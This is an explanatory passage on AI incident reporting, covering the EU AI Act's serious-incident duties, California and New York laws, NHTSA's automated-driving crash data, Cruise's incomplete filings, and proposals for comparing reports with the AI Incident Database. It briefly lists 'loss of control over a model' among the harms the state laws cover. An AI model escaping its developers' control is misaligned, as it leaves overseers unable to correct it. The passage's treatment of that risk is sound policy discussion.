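If companies had to report failures, incident counts would depend less on journalists and on which cases regulators choose. The EU's AI Act has the broadest requirement, under which providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. A report could lead to an investigation even if the victims never learned that AI was involved. But the company still has to notice the problem, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

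The AI incident reporting laws in California and, from 2027, New York apply to only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so they would not require a lender to report a biased score or an employer to report an age filter. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

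Because the authorities need not publish these reports, outside researchers may continue to depend on the news. Authorities such as the EU's AI Office could help without identifying any company by comparing their reports with the AI Incident Database and publishing the number of matches. This would give researchers a second list that did not come from newspapers, which capture-recapture needs.

Car crashes are the main exception to the secrecy. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems, and it publishes much of the data. Mengesha and colleagues rank vehicle crash filings among the strongest sources for estimating harm. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential, including the written description of the crash. Their reports can also be incomplete. Cruise filed two that left out that its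 taxi had dragged a woman along the road.

Paeth and colleagues warn that even mandatory reporting will leave gaps, because companies may fail to log what a system did, or may lose or destroy the logs. A reporting law could reduce these gaps by requiring companies to keep the logs and to state in each report whether people wrote the system's rules or the system learned them from data.
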